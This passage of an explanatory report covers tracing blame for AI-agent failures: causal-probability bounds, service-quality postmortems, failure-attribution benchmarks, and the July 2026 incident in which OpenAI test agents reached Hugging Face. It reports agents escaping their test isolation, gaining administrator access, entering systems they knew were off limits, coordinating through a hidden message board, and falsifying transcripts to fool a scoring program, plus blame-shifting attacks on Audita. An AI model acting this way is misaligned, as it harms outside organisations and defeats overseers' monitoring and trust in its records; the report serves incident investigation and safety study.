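Here, the share of failures caused by the agent's change is (1.1 − 1.0) / 1.1, or about 9%. Of every 11 failures, ten would have happened anyway. The company can be certain that the change causes thousands of failures a day and still be unable to prove that it caused any particular one.

The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that nothing else that affects errors also influenced which payments got the new timeout. A randomised holdout ensures this. The formula also assumes that the change never prevents a failure. This is doubtful for a shorter timeout, which could save some payments by freeing connections sooner. In the extreme case, the change might prevent all the failures that would otherwise have happened and cause every one that did, and the totals would look the same. Without this second assumption,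 9% is only a lower bound, and the upper bound is 100%.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a risk to more than double before holding someone responsible. If there is no confounding, doubling makes the probability of necessity at least 50%. For the payment company, that would mean an error rate above 2.0%. But because 50% is a lower bound, the change could still be the probable cause of a given failure even if the error rate rose by less.

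Combining an experiment with records of what people actually did can narrow the range. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, an experiment finds that 16 in 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. From the experiment alone, the formula gives 12.5%. Outside the experiment, half of 2,000 patients choose the drug. Two of the 1,000 who take it die, as do 28 of the 1,000 who don't. Since 14 in 1,000 would die without the drug, we would expect 28 deaths if none of the 2,000 took it. The patients who avoided the drug already account for all 28, so both patients who died after choosing it would have survived without it. An operator might be in a similar position if an agent had applied a new setting only to the servers it considered healthiest.

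Details of a failure can also show whether the change caused it. Suppose timeouts rose from 0.2% of requests to 0.3%, and no other kind of error changed. The probability of necessity is then 0.1/0.3, or 33%, for a payment that timed out, and zero for one that the bank declined. If the service also logs answers that arrive too late, and the bank approved a payment that timed out after 2.4 seconds, that payment would almost certainly have gone through under the old timeout.

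The original bounds apply to outcomes with two values, such as success and failure. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends them to outcomes with several ordered levels. This suits services that can be fast, slow or unavailable.

### Faults that took weeks to find

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. An AI agent did not cause them. They came from the company's infrastructure, but they show how hard it is to find a problem that affects only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the details:

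- **Misrouted requests.** From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company balanced load on August 29 made this more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests.
- **Corrupted output.** A misconfiguration on August 25 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code. Anthropic rolled it back on September 2.
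- **A compiler bug.** New code on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates) exposed a dormant bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident. Some were affected much more than others, because once a user's request went to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. Other users saw nothing wrong, which made the reports seem contradictory.

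Anthropic deployed a fix for the misrouting on September 4, a month after it began. Its status report, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on September 12 that the company had identified the causes. Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

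Dilution among unaffected requests would have made the first fault hard to detect, even with good evaluations. In an invented example, Claude normally answers 70% of test questions correctly, but only 50% when misrouted. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall score falls by 0.16 points, and a two-group test would need about 1.3 million graded answers per group to detect the drop. With 16% affected, it would need about 3,300 per group. If engineers compared the two types of server directly, 90 answers from each would be enough. This large difference in sample size is another reason to record which configuration handled each request.

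An investigation may also find no single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team found no conclusive large problem behind complaints that its coding agent had got worse. The team instead suspected a combination of shifts in behaviour over time and several smaller issues. It used Codex itself to run evaluations and analyse the data.

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes, and again not to an agent's action. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning so that users would wait less. A change on March 26 was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, the company added an instruction to keep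 answers short, which made Claude worse at coding.

Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments also made the March 26 bug harder to reproduce, and finding and confirming its cause took over a week.

An instruction telling Claude to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers then used a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from Claude's instructions to see what difference each one made. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place. If that means three percentage points from a normal score of 70%, a two-group test would need about 3,800 graded tasks per version to detect it reliably. With 300 tasks per version, the test would miss the drop almost nine times out of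 ten.

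## When several agents took part, can the responsible one be identified?

Measuring the harm from a change doesn't show which agent was responsible when several worked on it. In the earlier example, the first of three agents summarised the shop's complaints as "prices must update within five minutes", the second proposed a shorter expiry time and the third set it. Suppose no customer had mentioned a time, so the first agent had added the five-minute limit itself. Researchers use the term *failure attribution* for the search for the agent and step at which such a joint run went wrong.

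*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later steps follow correctly from there, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the failure is attributed to the earliest. In the shop, that is the first agent's summary. The third agent's edit also qualifies, since that agent could have checked the database load and chosen 15 minutes. Picking the earliest error is a sensible convention for repairs, because later agents often just pass a mistake on, but it doesn't clear the later agents of responsibility.

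### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs for a benchmark called Who&When. The tasks are real-world questions that may require browsing the web or reading files. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled a team of agents specifically for the question, and the run lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

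Three experts split the logs among themselves and, for each log, named one responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. They discussed the 15 to 30% of labels they were unsure about until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The "right answers" are therefore expert judgments about a counterfactual, based on reading logs and revisiting web pages.

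Zhang and colleagues then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the same answers. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Showing it one step at a time until it identified a mistake worked best for naming the exact step, with 14.2% accuracy. Each figure averages over the short and long logs, and over trials in which the model was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question. Random guessing would score about 21% for agents and 12% for steps, so the models did much better than chance at naming the agent but only slightly better at naming the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the exact step was close to zero.

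### What later methods achieve

Later researchers mostly tried to present the log to the model in a more useful form. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, used statistical tests to look for causal links between steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, had a language model divide each run into subtasks and write down what each one should have achieved. Their method, CHIEF, works backwards from the subtasks that fell short and rules out any error that a later step corrected.

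*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, August 2026) describes the most accurate of these methods. One agent turns the log into a graph, linking two actions if the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way connected to the failure. A second agent follows the links back from a suspicious action, and moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there. In the shop, it would trace the 5-minute setting back to the proposal, and then to the invented time limit in the summary.

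These are the shares of exact steps that each method found without knowing the correct answer to the question:

| Method | Model | Short logs (at most 10 steps) | Longer logs (up to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Statistical causal links | GPT-4o | 36.0% | 18.2% |
| Causal graph (CHIEF) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% |
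| Whole log at once | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

CHIEF's headline figure of 52.0% is for the short logs with the correct answer available. An operator investigating a live failure may not have that answer.

Much of the progress came from better models. On the short logs, reading the whole log at once found 13.5% of the steps with GPT-4o and 46.4% with Claude Opus 5. Adding the influence graph raised this by another 8.8 points, to 69 of 125 steps. The previous best method found 65 of 126, so the small lead could easily be luck. On the longer logs, the influence graph found 17 of 58, the same as CHIEF.

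The graph helped most with errors late in a run. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy on failures at step five or later rose from 10.8% to 40.5% (from 4 to 15 of 37 failures). This comparison apparently also used the short logs. Even before the improvement, about three quarters of the wrong answers named the right agent but the wrong step. Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of answers on the short logs were within three steps of the label, but that range can cover seven steps of a ten-step log.

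Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements with the labels. Wang and colleagues show a run that failed at step 19 because a requirement for a five-minute walk was ignored. It is unclear whether the coordinating agent should have passed the requirement on at step 14 or the browsing agent should have respected it at step 16. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error, but a different agent was labeled as responsible.

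### Replay

Replay means running a recorded episode again with one action changed, to see whether the outcome changes. Anyone who only reads the log has to guess what would have happened. In the shop's case, engineers could replace the first agent's summary with "customers are seeing old prices" and let the other two agents continue from there. If the third agent still sets 5 minutes, the invented time limit made no difference.

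But language models usually generate text partly at random, so the agents may act differently in a rerun even if the engineers change nothing. Suppose the original summary leads to a harmful setting in 60% of reruns. One harmless run with the altered summary would then be weak evidence that the summary made a difference, because 40% of unaltered reruns are harmless too. The engineers have to replay both versions many times and compare how often each leads to a harmful setting.

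Du and Chen give a rule for how large the gap must be. If the engineers run each version n times and accept a risk α of naming a false cause, the observed failure rate must fall by the smallest effect they care about plus

2 × √[ln(4/α) / 2n]

With α at 5%, that margin is 30 percentage points for 100 runs of each version and 9 points for 1,000 runs of each. The rule is cautious, and an ordinary significance test would need a smaller gap, but engineers still can't confirm a modest effect with a few reruns.

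Whoever runs a replay can avoid the randomness if they control the model and fix its weights, random seeds and tool versions. Even then, Du and Chen had to run replays one at a time, because a server that processes several requests together may add numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences can change the output. Operators who use a model over the internet usually can't control any of this.

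Monday's run is also hard to replay because the prices, complaints and database load have changed since then. Repeating the agents' tool calls could alter live settings or email customers a second time. The engineers can give the agents the recorded tool results instead, but only as long as the altered run makes the same calls. If the second agent now checks the database load, which it didn't do on Monday, there is no recorded result to give it. To find out whether checkout would have kept working, the engineers would need a working copy of the shop as it was on Monday morning and a simulation of Friday's customers.

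Rerunning a failed task can still be worthwhile. The best score on the longer logs in Bakish and colleagues' tables is 41.4%, by FAMAS, which repeats the task many times and looks for actions that tend to accompany failure. However, FAMAS had access to the correct answer.

### When the infrastructure is at fault

Replay finds only the causes that engineers think to alter. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) measures what they miss by altering only the agent's decisions. In one simulated case, a customer pays for a $24.99 order, but the message confirming the payment never reaches the payment processor, and messages from the bank arrive out of sequence. The agent keeps checking the processor, sees no payment and escalates the case, which leaves the merchant $28 worse off.

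An analysis that varies only the agent's steps attributes the whole $28 loss to the agent for not shipping the goods immediately. But the agent did not yet have evidence that the customer had paid. Sharma also reruns the case with each message fault repaired, and finds that repairing either of the two removes the loss. Each fault is therefore assigned $14 under the Shapley value, which averages the difference a fault makes over every order in which the faults could be added.

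Sharma planted known causes in 545 such episodes. Message faults caused the loss in 365 of them, and the agent's own decisions caused it in 180. The agent-only analysis was right about all 180 but wrong about all 365, and it wrongly attributed $114,383 in losses to the agent. Sharma points out that it was bound to get those 365 wrong because it could not identify a message as a cause. Repairing what it identified instead recovered none of the loss. Searching for the smallest set of messages that would remove the loss if repaired together recovered all of it, with an average of 2.3 replays per episode.

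An operator can also divide an average loss between the infrastructure and the agent by comparing three runs: the actual one, the same agent with every message repaired, and the best available agent with every message repaired. For one rule-based agent that lost $214 on average, about $160 came from faulty messages, $22 came from the agent's decisions, and even the best agent would have lost the other $31. The infrastructure's share can be negative. An agent that shipped at the first sign of payment lost about $11 less per episode with the faults than without them, because some of the missing messages would have led it to ship too early.

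Sharma's agents were fixed programs, not language models, so every replay was exact. The agent-only analysis was also Sharma's own simplified version, but Sharma reports that three published replay methods also vary only the agent's steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioners' records, supports the wider concern. It finds that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

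### A definition that allows for shared causes

Who&When requires a single responsible agent, which doesn't suit a failure with two sufficient causes. The shop's cache change and its live stock counter were each enough to make checkout fail during the sale. Suppose a different agent made each change. Let C = 1 if the first agent changed the cache, T = 1 if the second added the counter, and F = 1 if checkout failed. Then F is 1 if C or T is 1.

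The but-for test, as before, clears both. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a definition that doesn't. A set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and possibly some other facts W that we hold at their actual values w, such that φ would not have happened. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
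3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The square brackets contain what we set by hand, and ¬φ means that φ doesn't happen.

C = 1 is not a cause by itself. If we set C to 0, T is still 1, so checkout fails. Holding T at its actual value doesn't help, because that value is 1. For the same reason, T = 1 is not a cause by itself. But if we set both to 0, checkout works, so the pair is the cause and each agent's change is part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to a part of a cause in this sense.

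The facts W matter when one cause overtakes another. In the earlier faulty release example, W is the fact that the release did not go out.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, using the original version of the definition, which also lets us change the other facts. An action's degree is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this action. If the stock counter were off, checkout's failure would depend on the cache change. So k is 1, and each agent's degree is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's own example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every supporter has degree 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

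Each of the forty agents that added half a point of load also has a degree of responsibility of 1/7. Getting Friday's load below 100% requires undoing seven of their changes, so undoing one agent's change makes the difference only if six others are undone too. The forty degrees add up to almost six, so they are not shares of the responsibility. They also don't reflect the size of each contribution. In an example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. If 50 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, each company has degree 1/2.

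Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent knew or should have known. If only the cache agent added load, and it had reason to expect a 20% chance of a sale that week, its responsibility for the failure is 1 but its blame is 0.2.

### Audita

Du and Chen's auditing system, Audita, combines this definition with signed records and replay. Each message between agents carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it responds to, and the effect it is supposed to have. After a failure, Audita follows these references back from the harm. It drops any command whose effect never arrived, then searches the remaining commands for actual causes. A cause X with supporting facts W gets the grade

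1 / (number of facts in X + number of facts in W)

For the cache change and the stock counter, X contains two facts and W contains none, so each agent again gets 1/2. Audita then reruns the episode without the suspected cause and reports that cause only if the risk of harm falls. It also adds its separate findings on duty and breach.

Du and Chen tested Audita on CulpaBench, over 1,000 simulated incidents whose structures they based on 42 public reports of robot accidents. They measured error by adding up the differences between the degrees of responsibility each method reported and the true ones. Across five kinds of incident, Audita's error was zero, while language models acting as judges averaged 0.30 to 0.34. When two commands were each sufficient to cause the incident, the judges could name only one. Audita blamed nobody for the 300 accidents without a culprit.

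The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because CulpaBench calculates the true degrees by rerunning a simulator that Audita can also rerun. On a team of language models solving maths problems, Audita was less accurate, with an error of 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a judge. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%. Judges using the same model scored 41 to 51% for agents and 26 to 34% for steps. Audita's advantage therefore depends on being able to replay the incident.

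Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions. The first is that engineers can rerun every component exactly; if they can't, the evidence is only statistical. The second is that agents influence each other only through the recorded messages. The third is that nobody has stolen an agent's signing key, because Audita attributes everything signed with an agent's key to that agent.

The signatures protected the record. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy, they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts, but forgeries in the signed record had no effect. However, an agent with a valid key can shift blame without forging anything. It can wait for another agent's harmless message and do damage only if the message arrives, which makes the message a but-for cause of the damage. Du and Chen staged 600 attacks of this general kind, and in every one the innocent agent had full causal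 responsibility. Audita still didn't classify that agent as culpable, because the agent had broken no rule.

Audita can't trace influence outside the recorded messages, because there is no reference to follow. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the record, Audita could no longer trace 0.157 of the responsibility, but it assigned none of that share to innocent agents. Agents that share files, memory or a database can easily influence one another this way, as when the empty file sent agents in the AI Village looking for a contact list. In the shop example, the cache agent never sent checkout a message but affected it through the load on the database. Audita could trace that influence only if somebody had recorded the load and described how it affects checkout.

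### From short runs to weeks of live operation

None of these tests involved a live system running for weeks. The longest Who&When log has 130 steps, while a company whose agents make 180 changes a day has 1,260 changes to consider after a week, each from its own run. In the benchmark, the log contains the whole task and the model is told that the run failed, whereas an operator has to discover the failure and work out which runs were involved. The benchmark attributes every failure to an agent, so it can't measure how often a method would blame an agent for a network fault.

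Audita's exhaustive search also scales poorly. It took 62 seconds with 14 candidate causes, and the time roughly doubles with each additional one. With forty agents it would take about 130 years, although an engineer could take a shortcut if all forty changes were alike. Du and Chen also exclude harm that accumulates without a definite moment of failure, which is the kind the payment company's shorter timeout causes.

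These methods are more useful once engineers have narrowed the search by other means. In the shop, engineers can trace the jump in database load to configuration version 418, and from there to the run that made the change. That run may have only a few dozen steps. An influence graph could then suggest that the trouble started with the invented time limit. The methods identify the exact step around half the time on short logs and three times in ten on longer ones, so this suggestion is a lead that engineers could check against the complaints.

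Many uncertain verdicts can also be informative when combined. Although Zhang and colleagues' three methods were often wrong about individual runs of Magentic-One, all of them correctly identified its web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A company with a hundred failed runs could use such a result to decide which agent to improve first. This works only if the mistakes don't all point the same way. In Sharma's agent-only analysis they did, so a larger sample would just have attributed a larger sum to the agent.

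## How was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face traced to OpenAI's agents?

During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and July 13, 2026. An investigator in a benchmark starts with the right transcript, but here the evidence was split between two companies. Hugging Face had detailed logs of the intrusion but didn't know whose agents had carried it out, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know that they recorded an intrusion. Nobody connected the two sets of records until July 20.

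The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they could all download software from the same internal package server. The agents used that server as a message board, and the first signs of trouble appeared there.

### Signs before the intrusion

In August, OpenAI published a technical report that reconstructs the earlier events:

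| Date | Event | Who noticed at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent wrote an unexpected file to the package server | Apparently nobody | None |
| Around May 26 | Agents exchanged messages through the server, and some reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Not reported |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about network activity | On-call responders | They linked it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
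| July 4–5 | The server failed under the agents' traffic | Incident responders | They found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the server |

The message board grew out of agents' requests for help with ordinary problems. In May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own.

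The responders on June 27 came closest to understanding what was happening. They saw that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. But according to OpenAI, after the outage a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or why it mattered. The people deciding whether to resume the tests apparently did not have the responders' findings.

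Each sign also had a harmless or limited explanation. A stray file on a package server looks like clutter. A hacking test is expected to set off security alarms, so an alarm during one is weak evidence of a problem. A server that fails under heavy traffic may simply need more capacity. The responders who investigated the outage looked further. They removed a login that many agents had shared, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server's developer. But OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7 with the same kinds of task and model, and by July 8 agents had found another way out and started a new message board.

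OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It also says that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Stopping the run on June 27 would not have been enough by itself to prevent the intrusion, because the agents that entered Hugging Face came from runs that started on July 7 or later. OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests switched off until someone understood why the agents were communicating.

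### What each company could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from start to finish. The company had detected the break-in from a combination of signals in its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security data. It then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed a timeline, listed the credentials (passwords and access tokens) that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

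Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack data. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems a second time.

The log recorded what the intruder had done, but not which model was choosing the actions or who was running it. Hugging Face considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely available model without restrictions. Most of the work was actually done by an unreleased research model that its own developer was testing. Either guess would have been wrong, so Hugging Face was right to report that the model was unknown. By July 27, it could describe the source in the title of the technical account it published that day, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

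OpenAI learned of the intrusion from the public disclosure. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity on its internal systems. OpenAI says that the agents' actions against its own infrastructure contributed nothing to the intrusion at Hugging Face. But the investigation of the alert led to a user account at another company that earlier agents had been using to store files. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files.

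Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face had replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion on its own systems. It added that its investigation had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement the next day.

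Tracing the intrusion took some luck. The alert that led OpenAI to the answer concerned activity that began to draw attention six days after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face had an OpenAI hostname in its records and might have found the connection on its own, but its July 16 disclosure doesn't mention OpenAI.

### Why the matches are strong evidence

Any one of the three matches could have occurred even if OpenAI's agents were not the intruders. Credentials are long random strings, so two investigators would not list the same ones by accident, but OpenAI's agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where a different intruder could have found them too. The login for the outside account had also leaked publicly. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so one of its servers could have contacted Hugging Face for ordinary reasons.

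All three explanations are much less likely to have been true at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that two unrelated incidents would still have matching credentials one time in 50, the same outside account one time in 100 and the same hostname one time in 20. If these coincidences are independent, all three would occur together once in 50 × 100 × 20, or 100,000, cases. If the incidents were the same, all three matches would be almost certain. An investigator who started with odds of 1 to 100 that the incidents were the same would end with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor.

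But the matches were not fully independent, because OpenAI found the credentials in the outside account. Another intruder who had discovered that account might have taken the credentials from it, which would explain both matches. If the account and credentials count as one match, the three pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 2,000 instead of 100,000, and the investigator ends with odds of 20 to 1, or a 95% probability. That would justify stopping the tests and warning Hugging Face, but an investigator would still want direct evidence.

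The match between the companies' evidence is also more convincing because they gathered it separately. Hugging Face had replaced the two credentials before OpenAI mentioned them, so OpenAI's findings can't have influenced which ones it replaced. A few matches would have meant less if OpenAI had sent a thousand possible clues and asked whether any looked familiar.

The transcripts provided direct evidence, since they record the agents' actions against Hugging Face and their reasoning about those actions. The timing also fits. Hugging Face reports that it shut the intruder out on July 13, which is when agents in the transcripts found that their credentials had stopped working. With this evidence, the identification no longer depended on the three matches.

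### An outside review of 1,300 runs

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment for the review but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the results.

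The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with over 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13 and could remove non-public information from their report. The reviewers say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

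The reviewers could check what the agents did to Hugging Face, but the signs in May, the alert on July 19 and the quality of OpenAI's response were outside their scope. For these, readers must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

The reviewers tested whether their records were complete. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of these to an agent in their set, and a more thorough search by OpenAI later found six, so most of the agents involved were missing from the records.

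OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any ExploitGym run that mentioned the message board's location. This time the reviewers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to an agent but not a specific action. They found no author for the remaining message. With one miss in a sample of 100, the true share of messages that can't be traced to an agent could be as high as about 5%. Because some transcripts had gaps or ended early, the reviewers estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

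Any investigator who receives a selection of logs could run the same check with a second record that is independent of that selection. In this case, the second record was the message board.

The reviewers also had to work out the order of events, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

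### Relying on AI readers

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the reviewers delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents that took part in the intrusion also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on the research model.

METR reports several problems with the AI agents it used for the analysis. One left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another reported made-up differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent's summary didn't make clear that submitting a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description was deceptive. The reviewers noticed no deliberate lies by the analysis agents but doubt that they would have caught one. They also say that they could not have done a comparable review in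 the time they had without AI.

Such errors are very unlikely to explain the finding that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, especially since Hugging Face had its own log. They could more easily affect conclusions about why the agents did it, on which the two reports differ. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks that they were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their answers worked, so that they could fool it.

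An analysis agent classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scoring program in 97 cases and in solutions or earlier attempts in 89. It judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions for about 30%. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. METR's account is more detailed and probably closer to the truth, but the evidence for it is far weaker than the evidence that the agents were OpenAI's.

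### Which agent was responsible?

Around 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The transcripts show that one agent found working credentials and shared them, and the next day it discovered a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers. A different agent then ran its own commands there and became one of the main coordinators.

Removing any one agent might have changed little. On July 9, for example, two agents separately broke through the same layer of isolation, and other agents quickly reproduced the important steps against Hugging Face. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part in it. Under the but-for test, most of the individual agents might therefore not count as causes, just as none of the forty agents that added load to the shop's database does. For deciding what to fix,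 it is more useful to ask which shared conditions made a difference.

Impossible tasks were probably one reason agents found the message board. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model OpenAI tested, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with unsolvable tasks kept working for longer, which gave them more time to probe their surroundings and find it.

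The instructions seem to have mattered too. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and harness from its products instead of the simpler ones it uses to test research models. With this setup, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. These experiments are close to a replay with one condition changed, so they are better evidence than the 93%, which is only a correlation. But an agent in a later experiment may behave differently from one that finds hundreds of other agents already at work.

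### Transcripts that agents had falsified

Some of the agents had altered the evidence. METR found falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for something else to run instead.

OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts for cheating, but the agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts wanted to fool this scorer, not a human investigator. The falsified results METR found were all small, obvious experiments, and it found no agent that had managed to rewrite an earlier part of its transcript.

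The figure of 96 is a minimum because the automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Successful tampering would also be hard to detect. METR considers it unlikely that agents went straight from crude tests to perfect forgeries without leaving evidence of intermediate attempts. This argument is reasonable, but it can't rule out a rare exception.

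OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied for the investigation. OpenAI's statement can be true only if its graders and monitors read a different record. Neither report addresses the discrepancy, because both were published on the same day and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

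This hardly matters for the main finding, because Hugging Face's log came from a different company's systems and the two records agree about who did what to whom. But an operator with only an agent's transcript would have no independent record to check it against. The contents of the message board are somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had again gained administrator access to the server. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but could not rule it out.

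### Anthropic's search of past tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own tests. Anthropic began the search on July 23, two days after the disclosure (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). A week later it announced that it had found three cases. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests.

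In each case, a Claude model had accessed or interacted with a real organisation's systems. One model got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or of stolen or exposed sensitive information.

Here investigators worked in the opposite direction, from the agents' records to the victims. Two of the three organisations did not know that anyone had been in their systems until Anthropic told them. Investigators who waited for complaints would have found one case at most. This is a strong argument for searching transcripts even when nobody has reported damage, and for keeping them long enough to do so.

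There were three incidents among 141,000 transcripts, so the search also had to produce few false leads. Wrongly flagging one harmless run in a thousand would have produced about 141, few enough for people to check by hand, while flagging one in ten would have produced about 14,100. It is harder to know how many real incidents such a search missed, because there is no complete list to compare its results with.

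The causes differed from those at OpenAI. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic says the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. But many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In both cases, the harm required both the agents' actions and the faulty isolation, but the agents had different information.

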